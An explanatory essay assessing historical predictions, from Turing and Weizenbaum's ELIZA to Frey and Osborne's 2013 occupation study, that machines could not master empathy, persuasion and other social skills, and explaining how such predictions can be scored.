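# The track record of predictions that machines cannot master social and emotional skills

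## The social skills in question and how a prediction is scored

Social and emotional skills are the abilities people use to deal with one another, such as working out what someone else thinks, noticing that a friend is upset, persuading a committee or negotiating a price. Since 1950, scientists, economists and consultants have predicted that machines would not master these skills, or would master them last. Some gave a date, and others wrote "never". Enough time has passed to assess these predictions.

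Scoring a prediction requires knowing which skill it named, what sort of claim it made, and how good the machine had to be. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, wrote that computers struggled even with simplified social tasks in which the two sides exchanged only text. Thirteen years later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reported that AI systems had shifted people's opinions further in text chats than championship debaters had. The later result does not refute the earlier statement, which correctly described the computers of 2013. It also does not test Frey and Osborne's forecast, which concerned occupations, because an experiment with debaters does not measure how many people still earn a living by persuading others.

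### The skills

Suppose Dan wants £4,000 for his late father's car, and Priya comes to look at it. The timing belt is due for an expensive replacement. Priya knows this because she has read the service book, which Dan has never opened.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends, including any false beliefs. Priya uses it when she realises that Dan believes the car is in good order and is not trying to cheat her.

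"Empathy" covers three different things. Cognitive empathy is recognising what another person feels and why, as when Dan is curt and Priya sees that he is grieving. Felt empathy is sharing or being moved by another's feeling, which requires having feelings. Priya, who lost her own father last year, feels her throat tighten. Perceived empathy is how understood and cared for the recipient of a response feels, or how empathic the response seems to raters. Each can occur without the others. Priya might be close to tears and still say something clumsy that makes Dan feel worse, while someone who feels nothing might find exactly the right sentence. An experiment that asks recipients or raters for a score measures perceived empathy and gives little evidence of what the writer understood or felt.

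Frey and Osborne took their definitions of persuasion and negotiation from O\*NET, a database of occupations developed for the US Department of Labor. In O\*NET, persuasion means getting others to change their minds or behaviour. Priya persuades Dan if he comes to accept that the belt needs replacing. Researchers usually report a persuasive effect in percentage points. This is the average shift in agreement after a message or conversation, compared with a control group. O\*NET describes negotiation as bringing others together and trying to reconcile their differences, which sounds more like mediation. The word also covers bargaining, where people who want different things look for terms they will all accept. Dan and Priya bargain when they settle on £3,500 and agree that he keeps his father's key ring. She could have made that deal without changing his opinion of the car, so a machine might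 be good at one of these skills and poor at the other.

### How a language model could learn them

Most of the recent results come from large language models, programs trained to predict the next piece of text in human writing and then adjusted using human ratings and other feedback. In the first stage, pre-training, the program receives the start of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, typically a word or part of a word. The training software then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the author's actual continuation slightly more likely, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses a short story to show why this might teach something social. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly,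 a program has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know and what David wants. Human writing is full of such situations, so getting better at predicting it should also make a program better at representing beliefs and motives, without programmers writing rules for them. Frey and Osborne had assumed that people would have to supply machines with common sense that people themselves find hard to put into words. Pre-training avoids the need to do so. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, quotes a 2018 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of this kind of AI, said that such a system has lots of linguistic knowledge "but it wasn't put in by people".

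After pre-training, a model will continue a cruel conversation as readily as a kind one, so developers add a second stage, post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods, which include further training on selected conversations and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a separate model trained on human ratings scores the replies, and high-scoring replies become more likely. If raters prefer answers that acknowledge a person's distress before offering advice, the model will produce more of those answers, whether or not anyone set that as a goal. Raters see only the words, so this stage can reward only perceived empathy. Marks and colleagues think post-training works mainly by selecting and refining one character, the helpful assistant, from the many that the model learned to imitate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. An experiment in *Story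 Imprinting* (2026) fits this account well. Researchers trained models further on only third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could carry over to the assistant.

### Kinds of prediction

An in-principle claim is that no machine could ever have the skill. One working machine refutes it, but no number of failures can prove it. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, mentions a Pew Research Center survey in which many respondents believed that "uniquely human characteristics" such as empathy would never be automated. Whether that belief has held up depends on which kind of empathy they meant. Susskind thinks machines have made substantial progress on the cognitive kind and none on the felt kind, and expects no change until someone builds a machine that is in some sense conscious. He may well be right, but his argument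 is about consciousness, and an experiment that compares condolences could not test it, because a machine that felt grief and one that felt nothing could type the same words.

Most predictions that can be scored are capability claims, which are predictions that machines will not perform a task at a stated level by a stated or implied date. A capability claim can be scored as wrong as soon as a machine reaches that level before the deadline, but it can't be scored as correct until the deadline has passed.

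Job claims predict that occupations built on the skill will not be automated. Forecasters often infer them from capability claims, but either kind of claim can be true when the other is false. A machine may be able to do a task and still be too expensive to use. Susskind's example is the laundry-folding robot, which outperforms a human cleaner but costs far more. A machine may also take over the work without acquiring the skill, in which case the capability claim is right and the job claim is wrong. Automated checkouts replaced friendly cashiers without reproducing the friendliness, because customers wanted to pay for their shopping and the pleasant exchange at the till had been part of how they did it.

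Some predictions about jobs include an unstated claim about felt empathy. MIT Sloan, describing a study by the researchers Loaiza and Rigobon, reports that AI may detect emotions while humans can share what a person is experiencing, then moves directly to occupations. That contrast between AI and humans is a claim about inner experience. Whether it protects anyone's job depends on whether patients or customers will pay for shared feeling, which is a separate question with its own evidence.

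Acceptance claims predict that people will not want the skill from a machine, however well it performs. People who make these claims can point to chess. Computers have outplayed the world champion since 1997, yet chess between humans is as popular as it has been in decades, because spectators care who is playing. One way to test an acceptance claim is to show people identical words and vary only what they are told about the author. The label effect is the change in their reaction when they learn that a machine wrote the words.

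Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about automating a range of occupations, first with AI as it was at the time and then with an imagined AI that outperformed humans for less money. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Much of the apparent refusal to accept machines is therefore doubt about their performance. Opposition to automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not change. Respondents were judging an imaginary product, though, and may behave differently when a real one is free and available at any hour.

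Friis and Riley describe that remaining opposition as moral, and moral claims need to be kept separate from the others. The claim that a machine *ought not* to hear confession or sentence a prisoner is not a prediction, so no performance can refute it. But Susskind points out that some moral arguments depend on results, such as the argument that a human must decide because a human can explain the decision. A machine that explained its decisions better would weaken that argument. A moral argument that does not depend on results is a view about who should decide. A survey can count the people who hold that view, but the view gets no score as a forecast.

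### Four standards of mastery

People commonly use four standards for how well a machine must do something before they say it "can" do it. Those who disagree about whether machines can do something are often using different standards.

The lowest is passing a written test, a set of questions with agreed answers. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but it is also easy to conclude too much from them. Wright gave ChatGPT one story, about a pupil whom a teacher humiliates in class, and asked what a classmate with a crush on the pupil's girlfriend would feel. The program answered schadenfreude, which convinced Wright that language models have cognitive empathy. They may, but one good answer is weak evidence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with human abilities, gives the usual warnings that a model may have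 seen the test items in its training text and that a test may fail to isolate the ability it is named after. It recommends private questions in several formats, with an outside party checking the results. It also reports large gaps in the existing tests of social cognition.

The next standard is matching ordinary people in an experiment. Burnell and colleagues propose giving a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education the same tasks, instructions and tools as the machine. The machine's score is the percentage of those people it outperforms. A system above the median does at least as well as half of them.

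Beating experts differs from scoring near the top of a random sample of adults, since a sample of a thousand may not include one professional mediator. A comparison with experts also depends on whether the test uses the skills they have practised. Someone who has spent ten years persuading strangers on doorsteps can't use voice, facial expressions or posture in a text chat.

The last standard is that a system works in ordinary use, with people who have their own aims and no experimenter in charge. Mistakes here cost money, and a correct reply that arrives too late is useless. What the system tends to do also matters as much as what it can do at its best. Burnell and colleagues state that tests of ability do not replace trials in the setting where a system will work. This standard is usually the hardest to meet, but the checkout met it without any social skill.

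An invented forecast from 2015 shows how much the choice matters: "By 2025 no computer will be able to haggle over a used car as well as a person." Everything in the table is also invented and concerns the same program in the same year.

| Standard | Invented result in 2025 | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| Written test | The program answers 92 of 100 questions about bargaining correctly; the average adult answers 80 | Wrong |
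| Ordinary people | In text chats over an imaginary car, it gets prices as good as those that 400 volunteers get | Wrong |
| Experts | Twenty professional car dealers do better than the program by £300 a sale | Right |
| Ordinary use | A chain of dealers puts it online; customers learn that it gives way whenever they mention a rival offer, and the chain withdraws it | Right |

The forecaster wrote "as well as a person", which most naturally means an ordinary adult, so the second row should decide, and the forecast failed. If the wording had been "as well as a dealer", the third row would decide and the forecast would stand. Many real predictions are vaguer than either, and an honest scorer gives the verdict under each standard the words allow. Scorers should not pick the row after seeing the results, because a defender of the forecast could then move to a harder standard each time a machine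 met one, and a critic could call the forecast wrong as soon as a machine met the easiest.

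## 1950 to 1997: Early claims about kindness, love and therapy

### Turing's list

The earliest predictions are known mainly from a reply to them. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator types questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. He then went through the objections he expected. Some critics granted that machines might do everything he had described, but insisted that nobody would ever make one do certain other things, such as be kind or friendly, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or make someone fall in love with it. Turing did not name these critics, so the list is a summary of their case by someone who thought they were wrong.

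Turing noticed that the critics rarely gave reasons, and he thought most of them were generalising from experience. People see thousands of machines that are ugly and useless for anything but one narrow job, he argued, so they conclude that all machines must be like that. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the limitations to lack of storage. Until recently, a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare, and the computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits. Turing guessed that a good player of his game would need about a billion, some six thousand times as many.

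He also suspected that many of the objections were really about consciousness. If he described a method by which a machine could do one of the things on the list, the critic was usually unimpressed, because the critic thought any mechanical method was "really rather base". Someone who doubts that a machine can behave kindly should be interested in a design for one that does. If no design could change the critic's mind, the objection is that the machine would behave kindly without feeling anything.

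This diagnosis fits some items on the list better than others. The claim that a machine cannot make someone fall in love with it is about what happens to a person, so one user who falls in love refutes it, and by the 2020s some users of companion chatbots said they had. No transcript could confirm or rule out that a machine itself falls in love, if that means having the feeling. A claim about kindness could be of either type, depending on whether the critic meant kind acts or kind motives. Turing did concede that a machine's inability to enjoy things like strawberries and cream would make it harder for people to be friends with it in the way they are with each other.

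Turing's own forecast was much easier to score than anything on the list. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. No program met that standard by 2000, and language models met it about 25 years late. Turing explained well why the pessimists were overconfident, but he could not use that explanation to predict how long the work would take.

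### Jefferson's objection

Turing took his statement of the argument from consciousness from *The mind of mechanical man*, a published lecture by Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester. Jefferson (1949) said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. He said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or "grief when its valves fuse", or be warmed by flattery. A machine might "artificially signal" such feelings, but he dismissed that as "an easy contrivance".

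Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, each of us could know only that we ourselves think. People avoid arguing about this forever by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine replies that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep giving answers like these.

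Turing's reply works better against Jefferson's aside that artificial signalling was an easy contrivance than against his main claim that no mechanism could feel. People have a reason besides politeness to believe that others feel, which is that others have similar bodies and upbringings. A computer has neither, so Jefferson could doubt the machine without doubting his neighbours. Turing accepted that there was some mystery about consciousness and said only that his own question could be answered without solving it. Jefferson's main claim therefore remains untested, and conversation with a machine can't test it. His aside was a claim about engineering. It was true if he meant something like a recording, as Turing thought, but badly wrong if he meant convincing emotional conversation, which took engineers another seventy years or so.

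### How ELIZA worked

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a simple conversation program called ELIZA. Its best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers. Such therapists encourage clients to do most of the talking and often repeat clients' own words back to them. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of Weizenbaum and his program, quotes his explanation that he chose a therapist because a therapist can get away with "knowing almost nothing of the real world".

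Weizenbaum, in *ELIZA*, his 1966 paper, described the procedure. The user typed a sentence, and the program looked for words that were in its dictionary of keywords, the largest of which held about fifty. Each keyword came with templates for cutting a sentence into pieces and rules for building a reply out of them. One line from the published conversation shows the steps:

| What the program does | Text at that point |
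|---|---|
| Receives the user's sentence | Well, my boyfriend made me come here. |
| Finds no keyword before the comma, so deletes everything up to it | my boyfriend made me come here |
| Swaps "my" for "your" and "me" for "you" | your boyfriend made you come here |
| Treats "my" as a keyword and applies a template that splits the sentence after "your" | your / boyfriend made you come here |
| Joins the pieces and prints them | YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE |

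Other rules added a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program could find "you" and "me", keep the words between them, and print "What makes you think I hate you". It would have handled "admire" the same way as "hate". When a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed an empty remark or went back to something the user had said earlier.

Weizenbaum also ranked the keywords. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody", and the program responded to "everybody" because it ranked higher. He thought people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, so the program could answer "Who in particular are you thinking of". The question is perceptive, but the insight behind it was Weizenbaum's, and the program had no representation of what the user felt or believed. He compared it to a foreigner who understands only the words "I am" in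 "I am very unhappy these days" and, wanting to seem sympathetic, asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

### Why users' attachment alarmed Weizenbaum

Weizenbaum expected that once people understood how a program like ELIZA worked, "its magic" would, as he wrote in the 1966 paper, crumble "away". His secretary had watched him build it and knew what it was. Yet in his account, quoted by Berry and Ciston (2024), who have studied the ELIZA archives, she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He also recalled that many psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, were "instant converts" who pressed him to develop the program for clinical use.

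McCorduck (2020), in *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, tells a similar story from Stanford. The Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov visited in 1965 and asked to see a related program called Doctor. He typed that he was tired from travelling, the program asked about his family, and he began confiding his worries about his wife and children while others looked on.

These are anecdotes, and nobody counted the users who lost interest. Berry and Ciston think that Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations for the famous published one. They found a version from March 1965 in which the user hopes to get along with her father, rather than her mother as in the published version. They also point out that later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" of the transcript. A few good anecdotes are still enough to refute the claim that nobody would confide in something they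 knew to be a machine, but they don't show that confiding in it helped anyone. Nobody tested ELIZA in a clinic, and proper trials of therapy chatbots came decades later.

### What Weizenbaum said computers cannot do, and what they ought not to do

Weizenbaum's worries led to a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in which he was surprisingly generous about what computers could do, though it is easy to remember as a prediction that they would never be able to do a therapist's job. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI research, Weizenbaum quoted the book's statement that he saw no way to limit how intelligent a computer could in principle become. He also repeated its warning against calling something impossible "entirely on the grounds of our present ignorance", which is close to Turing's complaint about induction. *The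 Limits of Computation* quotes the book's statement that "computers can make psychiatric judgments", though Weizenbaum went on to liken such judgments to a sophisticated way of flipping coins.

His claim about what computers cannot do was narrower. He thought that because a computer does not grow up as a person among people, its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs. He put this most strongly in 1977, in remarks to the *New York Times* that Mental Floss' *'Please Tell Me Your Problem'* quotes. He said that love and loneliness come from our biological constitution, and that understanding them is "in principle impossible for the computer".

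Whether anyone can test that depends on what he meant by understanding. If he meant cognitive empathy, experiments can measure it. But his appeal to biology suggests that he meant knowing what loneliness feels like. If so, this is Jefferson's objection with a biological reason added, and it is just as hard to test. His premise about upbringing still looks correct, since a language model that has read many accounts of loneliness has not grown up as a lonely child, but it doesn't follow that the model will give worse answers.

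Most of the argument was about what computers *ought not* to do. Weizenbaum wrote that they ought not to make psychiatric or judicial decisions, because even their correct decisions would rest on grounds that no human being should accept. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, reports that Weizenbaum also rejected any project that would substitute a computer for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". McCarthy could not see the objection to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost in exchange. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects.

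From the start, reviewers of Weizenbaum's book blurred the difference between what computers cannot do and what they ought not to do. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, summarized the book as arguing that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, that computers can never fully understand human problems because language can't capture all of human experience, and that it is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy. On this reading, the moral conclusion would lose its support if a machine understood human problems well enough. McCarthy listed as the book's first main point that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans, but Weizenbaum flatly denied having said this.

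Buchanan's version is partly fair, because the objection to a computer's grounds for its decisions relies on the idea that its intelligence is alien. The worry about patients' view of themselves doesn't rely on that idea, and if anything it would be more pressing if a machine were good at therapy, since more people would use it. Much later, in an interview with Pörksen in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Weizenbaum said that there was little point in debating technical feasibility with AI enthusiasts, and that nobody should measure human dignity by what a machine can or cannot do.

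So better chatbots do not make the book's main thesis a failed forecast. But the thesis rests partly on a prediction that researchers could test. Weizenbaum feared that machine therapy "necessarily" induces a damaging self-image, and researchers could ask patients how they see themselves before and after treatment. His own evidence was an analogy with surgeons. He said many of them spend years treating patients as objects to cut and sew, and end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves.

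### Colby's forecast

Machine therapy appalled Weizenbaum, but the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who worked on the Doctor program that Yershov tried, was hopeful about it. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) wrote that "several hundred patients an hour could be handled by a computer system" built for the purpose. They added that the human therapist would help to design and run the system and "would not be replaced". The mental-health network EMHIC Global reproduces the passage in a magazine article on its website.

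Colby defended machine therapy by pointing to the shortage of therapists. According to McCorduck, patients in state psychiatric hospitals were lucky to see one once a month, and Colby argued that a program available at any time would be better than that, whatever its faults. When critics called machine therapy dehumanising, he replied that herding thousands of people into such hospitals was dehumanising already. Weizenbaum held that humans should be the ones to listen to human troubles, and Colby answered that no humans were available. McCorduck took Colby's side and later fell out with Weizenbaum, so her account is not neutral. But she reports that Weizenbaum found the idea repulsive even if Colby could make it work. If that is right, their dispute was not over whether machine therapy would work.

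The forecast said "could" and gave no date, so it had no deadline to miss. Part of it was reasonable, since computers already served many typists at once and needed only more hardware to serve several hundred. The hard part was making the conversation worth having, and Colby was far too optimistic about that for his own lifetime. According to his obituary in the Los Angeles Times (2001), the columnist Lawrence Magid tried Colby's therapy program in 1990 and typed that he thought he would feel better if he were thin. The program replied, "Why are you thin?" Colby's defence was that users enjoyed the mistakes. The obituary also reports a later and much smaller forecast, that many therapists would use computers to see several patients an hour instead of one.

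The pessimists saw clumsy machines and concluded that machines are always clumsy. Colby may have made the opposite mistake when he assumed that a useful course of therapy was not far off because his program could hold a short conversation. Mental Floss notes that ELIZA's limitations began to show after a dozen or so exchanges.

### Emotion recognition as an engineering goal

In 1997 Rosalind Picard, an engineer at MIT, published *Affective Computing*, which named a field of research on computers that recognise, express or respond to emotion. Picard treated recognising, expressing and having an emotion as separate problems, so engineers could work on the first two without settling the third. Signalling emotion artificially, which Jefferson had called an "easy contrivance", had become part of a research programme.

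Recognizing emotions was the easiest of these skills to measure. Researchers record people's faces, voices, heart rates or the sweat on their skin, and label each recording with an emotion. They train a program on some of the recordings and count how often it labels the rest correctly. The prediction "A machine will never know that I'm upset" is hard to score, but researchers can measure how often a program mistakes anger for fear, say in three recordings out of ten, and try to lower that rate.

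The programs of 1997 were still very limited. The better ones could sort a handful of facial expressions, usually ones that volunteers had posed in a laboratory. They did worse with voices, and worse still with people in everyday life. The labels could also be wrong, because a volunteer who smiles on request may not be happy. Even a program that labeled every feeling correctly would have had only half of cognitive empathy, which also includes understanding why someone feels that way. If a man whose father had just died smiled politely, a program could label him happy, and it had no way to find out about the death.

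## 2003 to 2018: Economists name social skills as a limit of automation

Engineers in Picard's field trained programs on labelled recordings, so nobody had to write down what an angry voice sounds like. The economists who made the next wave of predictions instead thought of computers as following rules. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used data from 1960 onwards to explain how computers had changed the work that American employers wanted. They assumed that computers replace people in tasks that a machine can do "by following explicit rules" and make people more productive at non-routine problem-solving and complex communication. In a draft from 2000, Autor and colleagues had described what computers do as "the execution of procedural or rules-based logic".

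### The routine-task model

The model classifies tasks rather than skills. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work that produces something, and a skill as a capability that a worker brings to tasks. These definitions allow for cases like automated checkout, which took over a task without acquiring the cashier's skills.

A task counts as routine in this model if people understand it well enough for a programmer to write out the steps. Autor and colleagues gave driving through a city and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as examples of non-routine tasks, though a commuter may find the driving routine in the everyday sense. Both kinds of task can be manual or cognitive. Among cognitive tasks, bookkeeping is routine and persuading someone is non-routine.

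Frey and Osborne restate the economics as a formula:

output = (susceptible labour + computers)^(1−β) × (non-susceptible labour)^β

In the 2003 version, the susceptible labour is routine work. How much each kind of work contributes depends on β, a number between 0 and 1. The formula adds computers to routine labour, so an employer can swap one for the other. It multiplies the result by non-routine labour, so non-routine labour becomes more valuable as computing gets cheaper. Suppose β is one half and a firm uses 100 units of each kind of work. It produces 100 units of output, and one more unit of non-routine work would add about 0.5. If cheap computers raise the routine total to 400, the firm produces 200 units. One more unit of non-routine work, such as persuading, would then add about 1, twice as much as before, while one more unit of routine work, such as filing, would add half as much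 as before.

Frey and Osborne thought the model had accurately predicted the effects of computers up to their own time but would soon stop working. The model is an account of the past, and it yields a forecast about social skills only if one also assumes that computers will keep needing rules that nobody can write.

### Complex communication and Polanyi's point

*The New Division of Labor* (Levy and Murnane, 2004), a book for general readers, took that further step. It opens with a 1964 memorandum in which the chemist Linus Pauling and others warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers would soon create mass unemployment. Levy and Murnane thought this was the wrong worry, because computers destroy some jobs and help to create others. In a passage that Publishers Weekly quotes, they wrote that each advance moves work towards "tasks requiring expert thinking and complex communication". According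 to a reviewer whom the publisher quotes, complex communication means getting information from people, understanding what it means, and persuading others of what to do about it. The term therefore covers much of theory of mind as well as persuasion.

In a passage of the book that Frey and Osborne quote, Levy and Murnane also gave the example of a driver turning left across traffic. They thought the driver had to take so much into account that programmers were unlikely ever to find rules that would reproduce the manoeuvre. Six years later, Google announced that it had made several Toyota Priuses fully autonomous. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down everything a driver knows, but Google's engineers didn't need to, because they had detailed maps and large sets of recorded driving data. The mistake was to assume that a computer can't do a task if nobody can state the rules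 for it.

David Autor later named this difficulty Polanyi's paradox, after the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. Priya, the buyer in the earlier example, could see that Dan was grieving. If someone asked her how she knew, she might mention his curt answers, but plenty of people are curt when they sell a car, and she couldn't list everything that made Dan different. *Can Computers Do Human?* (2016), an article from ATD, an association for workplace trainers, describes such knowledge as hard to write down because it contains a lot of "It depends on".

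Autor presented his argument in 2014 at Jackson Hole, an annual conference of economists and central bankers. He thought several kinds of job would probably resist automation over the next few decades because their routine tasks are "too intertwined with those requiring interpersonal and other human skills" (quoted in Kiersz, *Which jobs can’t be done by robots?*). He knew computer scientists were trying to overcome Polanyi's paradox with machines that infer unstated rules from human examples, but he thought the remaining difficulties were immense.

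The argument assumes that a machine can acquire a skill only if a programmer writes explicit rules for it. Nobody can fully describe how people read one another or win one another over, so on that assumption machines can't acquire those skills. But if a program can learn the pattern from examples, people don't need to describe it. They still have to supply good examples or recognise good results, but that is much easier. For example, a person can tell a kind letter from a cold one without being able to explain how to write either.

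### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne (2013) accepted much of this criticism. Handwriting and city driving had been textbook non-routine tasks, and programs that learned from data were now doing them. Frey and Osborne argued that, with enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task that did not run into an "engineering bottleneck". A bottleneck is a kind of task that makes any job that includes it hard to automate. They identified bottlenecks in perceiving and handling objects, in creative work, and in social intelligence, which they said mattered for negotiation, persuasion and care.

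They then estimated how exposed 702 US occupations were. Waiting tables shows how the method worked:

1. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O\*NET description of the job. They asked whether the best computer-controlled equipment of the time could do all of its tasks, given enough data. For waiters they answered no, and wrote down the label 0. They labelled 70 occupations in this way, choosing the ones they were most confident about.
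2. They took nine ratings of each occupation from O\*NET. Four concern social skills: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. The other five are finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces, originality and knowledge of fine arts. Most of the ratings describe how high a level of the skill the job needs. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is a low level and open-heart surgery is a high one.
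3. They trained a program called a Gaussian process classifier on the 70 labelled occupations. It gives similar scores to occupations with similar ratings. A job whose ratings are close to those of jobs labelled 1 gets a high score, and one close to jobs labelled 0 gets a low score. A job unlike any of the 70 gets a score near zero.
4. They converted each score *f* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of about 2.75 gives 0.94.
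5. Waiting tables came out at 0.94, even though they had labelled it 0.

On those nine ratings, waiting tables must have resembled jobs such as cashier, which Frey and Osborne had labelled 1 and the classifier scored at 0.97. They assumed that some of their labels were mistaken and wanted the classifier to correct them, so they kept the score of 0.94 for waiters. It is just as reasonable to conclude that the nine ratings leave out whatever had made them so confident about waiters. A table on Osborne's slides also shows the opposite disagreement for judicial law clerks, whom Frey and Osborne had labelled automatable but the classifier scored at only 0.41.

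The 94% figure for waiters is the estimated probability that "automatable" is the right label for a job with those ratings. It does not mean that 94% of waiters will lose their jobs, or that a machine can do 94% of the work. Frey and Osborne's best-known result is that occupations with a probability above 0.7 made up 47% of US employment. Occupations below 0.3 made up another 33%, and the rest were in between.

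They checked the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times with different halves. Its average score on a standard measure of accuracy was 0.89, which means it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of occupations, one labelled 1 and one labelled 0, about 89% of the time. So the labels were consistent with the ratings, but the check couldn't show that the labels were right, because it measured the predictions against the researchers' own opinions.

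The study provides no independent evidence that social skills resist automation, because Frey and Osborne chose the nine ratings for tasks they already believed were bottlenecks. Low-risk occupations had an average persuasion rating of 48, against 32 for high-risk occupations, and an average negotiation rating of 44, against 30. These gaps largely reflect the beliefs that went into the labels, so the case for a social bottleneck has to rest on the reasons Frey and Osborne gave for it.

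### Why they called social intelligence a bottleneck

Frey and Osborne gave their reasons in about a page. They wrote that recognising natural emotion in real time was still a hard problem, and that responding to it intelligently was harder. They added that computers struggled even when a conversation consisted only of text, so voices and faces could not be the whole difficulty. They cited the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on Turing's game, in which even sophisticated programs had failed to convince the judges that they were human. Frey and Osborne blamed this largely on the programs' lack of common sense.

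This was a fair description of the programs of 2013, but weaker evidence about later ones. Some of the best-known Loebner entrants ran on hand-written patterns. ALICE, which won three times, was in effect ELIZA with a much larger set of rules. Its failure to fool the judges suggested that hand-written rules were not enough for conversation, as one would expect from Polanyi's paradox. It was little evidence about programs that learn from examples, because nobody had yet trained one on nearly as much text as later models used.

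Frey and Osborne had most of what they needed for a different forecast. They described how Google improved its translation program by comparing its output with United Nations documents that human experts had translated into six languages, without anyone having to explain how a translator chooses words. But when they turned to conversation, they assumed that people would have to provide the missing knowledge. The only alternative they discussed was scanning and simulating an entire human brain, which they thought unlikely to work within a decade or two. They did not consider that a program might get better at conversation by using the enormous written record of people talking, arguing and consoling each other, as Google's program had got better at translation by using the UN documents. Few economists saw this possibility in 2013, when it was much harder to see than it is now.

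### What they predicted, and by when

The paper's statements about timing are not quite consistent. Near the beginning, Frey and Osborne say they will argue that computers will soon take over legal writing and truck driving but not persuading. Later they write that computers are unlikely to replace occupations involving complex social intelligence "over the next decade or two", which means until some time between 2023 and 2033. In their list of limitations, however, they say they avoid predicting how many years it will take to overcome the bottlenecks.

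They also did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, since that also depends on wages, regulation and public resistance. Popular accounts often left out these qualifications. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Research* (2015), an article first published in Harvard Business Review, describes the estimate as 47% of US jobs at risk "over the next two decades".

On the most generous reading, the claim about social occupations remains unresolved until about 2033, unless machines replace most therapists or mediators sooner. The remark about persuading is a claim about capability if it refers to the task itself. "Soon" is vague, but it can hardly mean as long as twenty years.

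Frey and Osborne predicted when jobs would be automated and in what order. They expected a first wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, followed by a plateau during which robots slowly got better at handling irregular objects. A second wave would begin only after engineers overcame the creative and social bottlenecks. This order would be wrong if machines could hold a good conversation before they could repair a boiler, regardless of what happened to employment by 2033.

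### Telemarketers and therapists

Their claim did not cover every job that consists of talking to people. They ranked telemarketing as the most likely of 702 occupations to be automated.

| Occupation | Hand label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational therapists | none | 0.003 |
| Mental health counselors | none | 0.005 |
| Clergy | 0 | 0.008 |
| Lawyers | 0 | 0.035 |
| Arbitrators, mediators and conciliators | none | 0.06 |
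| Childcare workers | 0 | 0.084 |
| Public relations specialists | none | 0.18 |
| Real estate sales agents | none | 0.86 |
| Insurance sales agents | none | 0.92 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | none | 0.96 |
| Telemarketers | none | 0.99 |

Frey and Osborne admitted that the results for sales seemed counterintuitive. They explained that cashiers, rental clerks and telemarketers deal with people all day, but these jobs "do not necessarily require a high degree of social intelligence". A telemarketer who reads from a script and hangs up after a refusal may need less of it than a mediator. So a company that replaces its cold callers with a program, even a very persuasive one, is doing what Frey and Osborne expected. Only the automation of jobs nearer the top of the table would count against their prediction.

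The boundary between jobs that could and could not be automated was not always convincing. Travel guides had a 0.057 probability of being automatable, and tour guides 0.91. Travel guides organise longer trips, but people in both jobs spend much of their time looking after groups of strangers, so it is hard to believe that one job is about sixteen times as likely to be automatable as the other.

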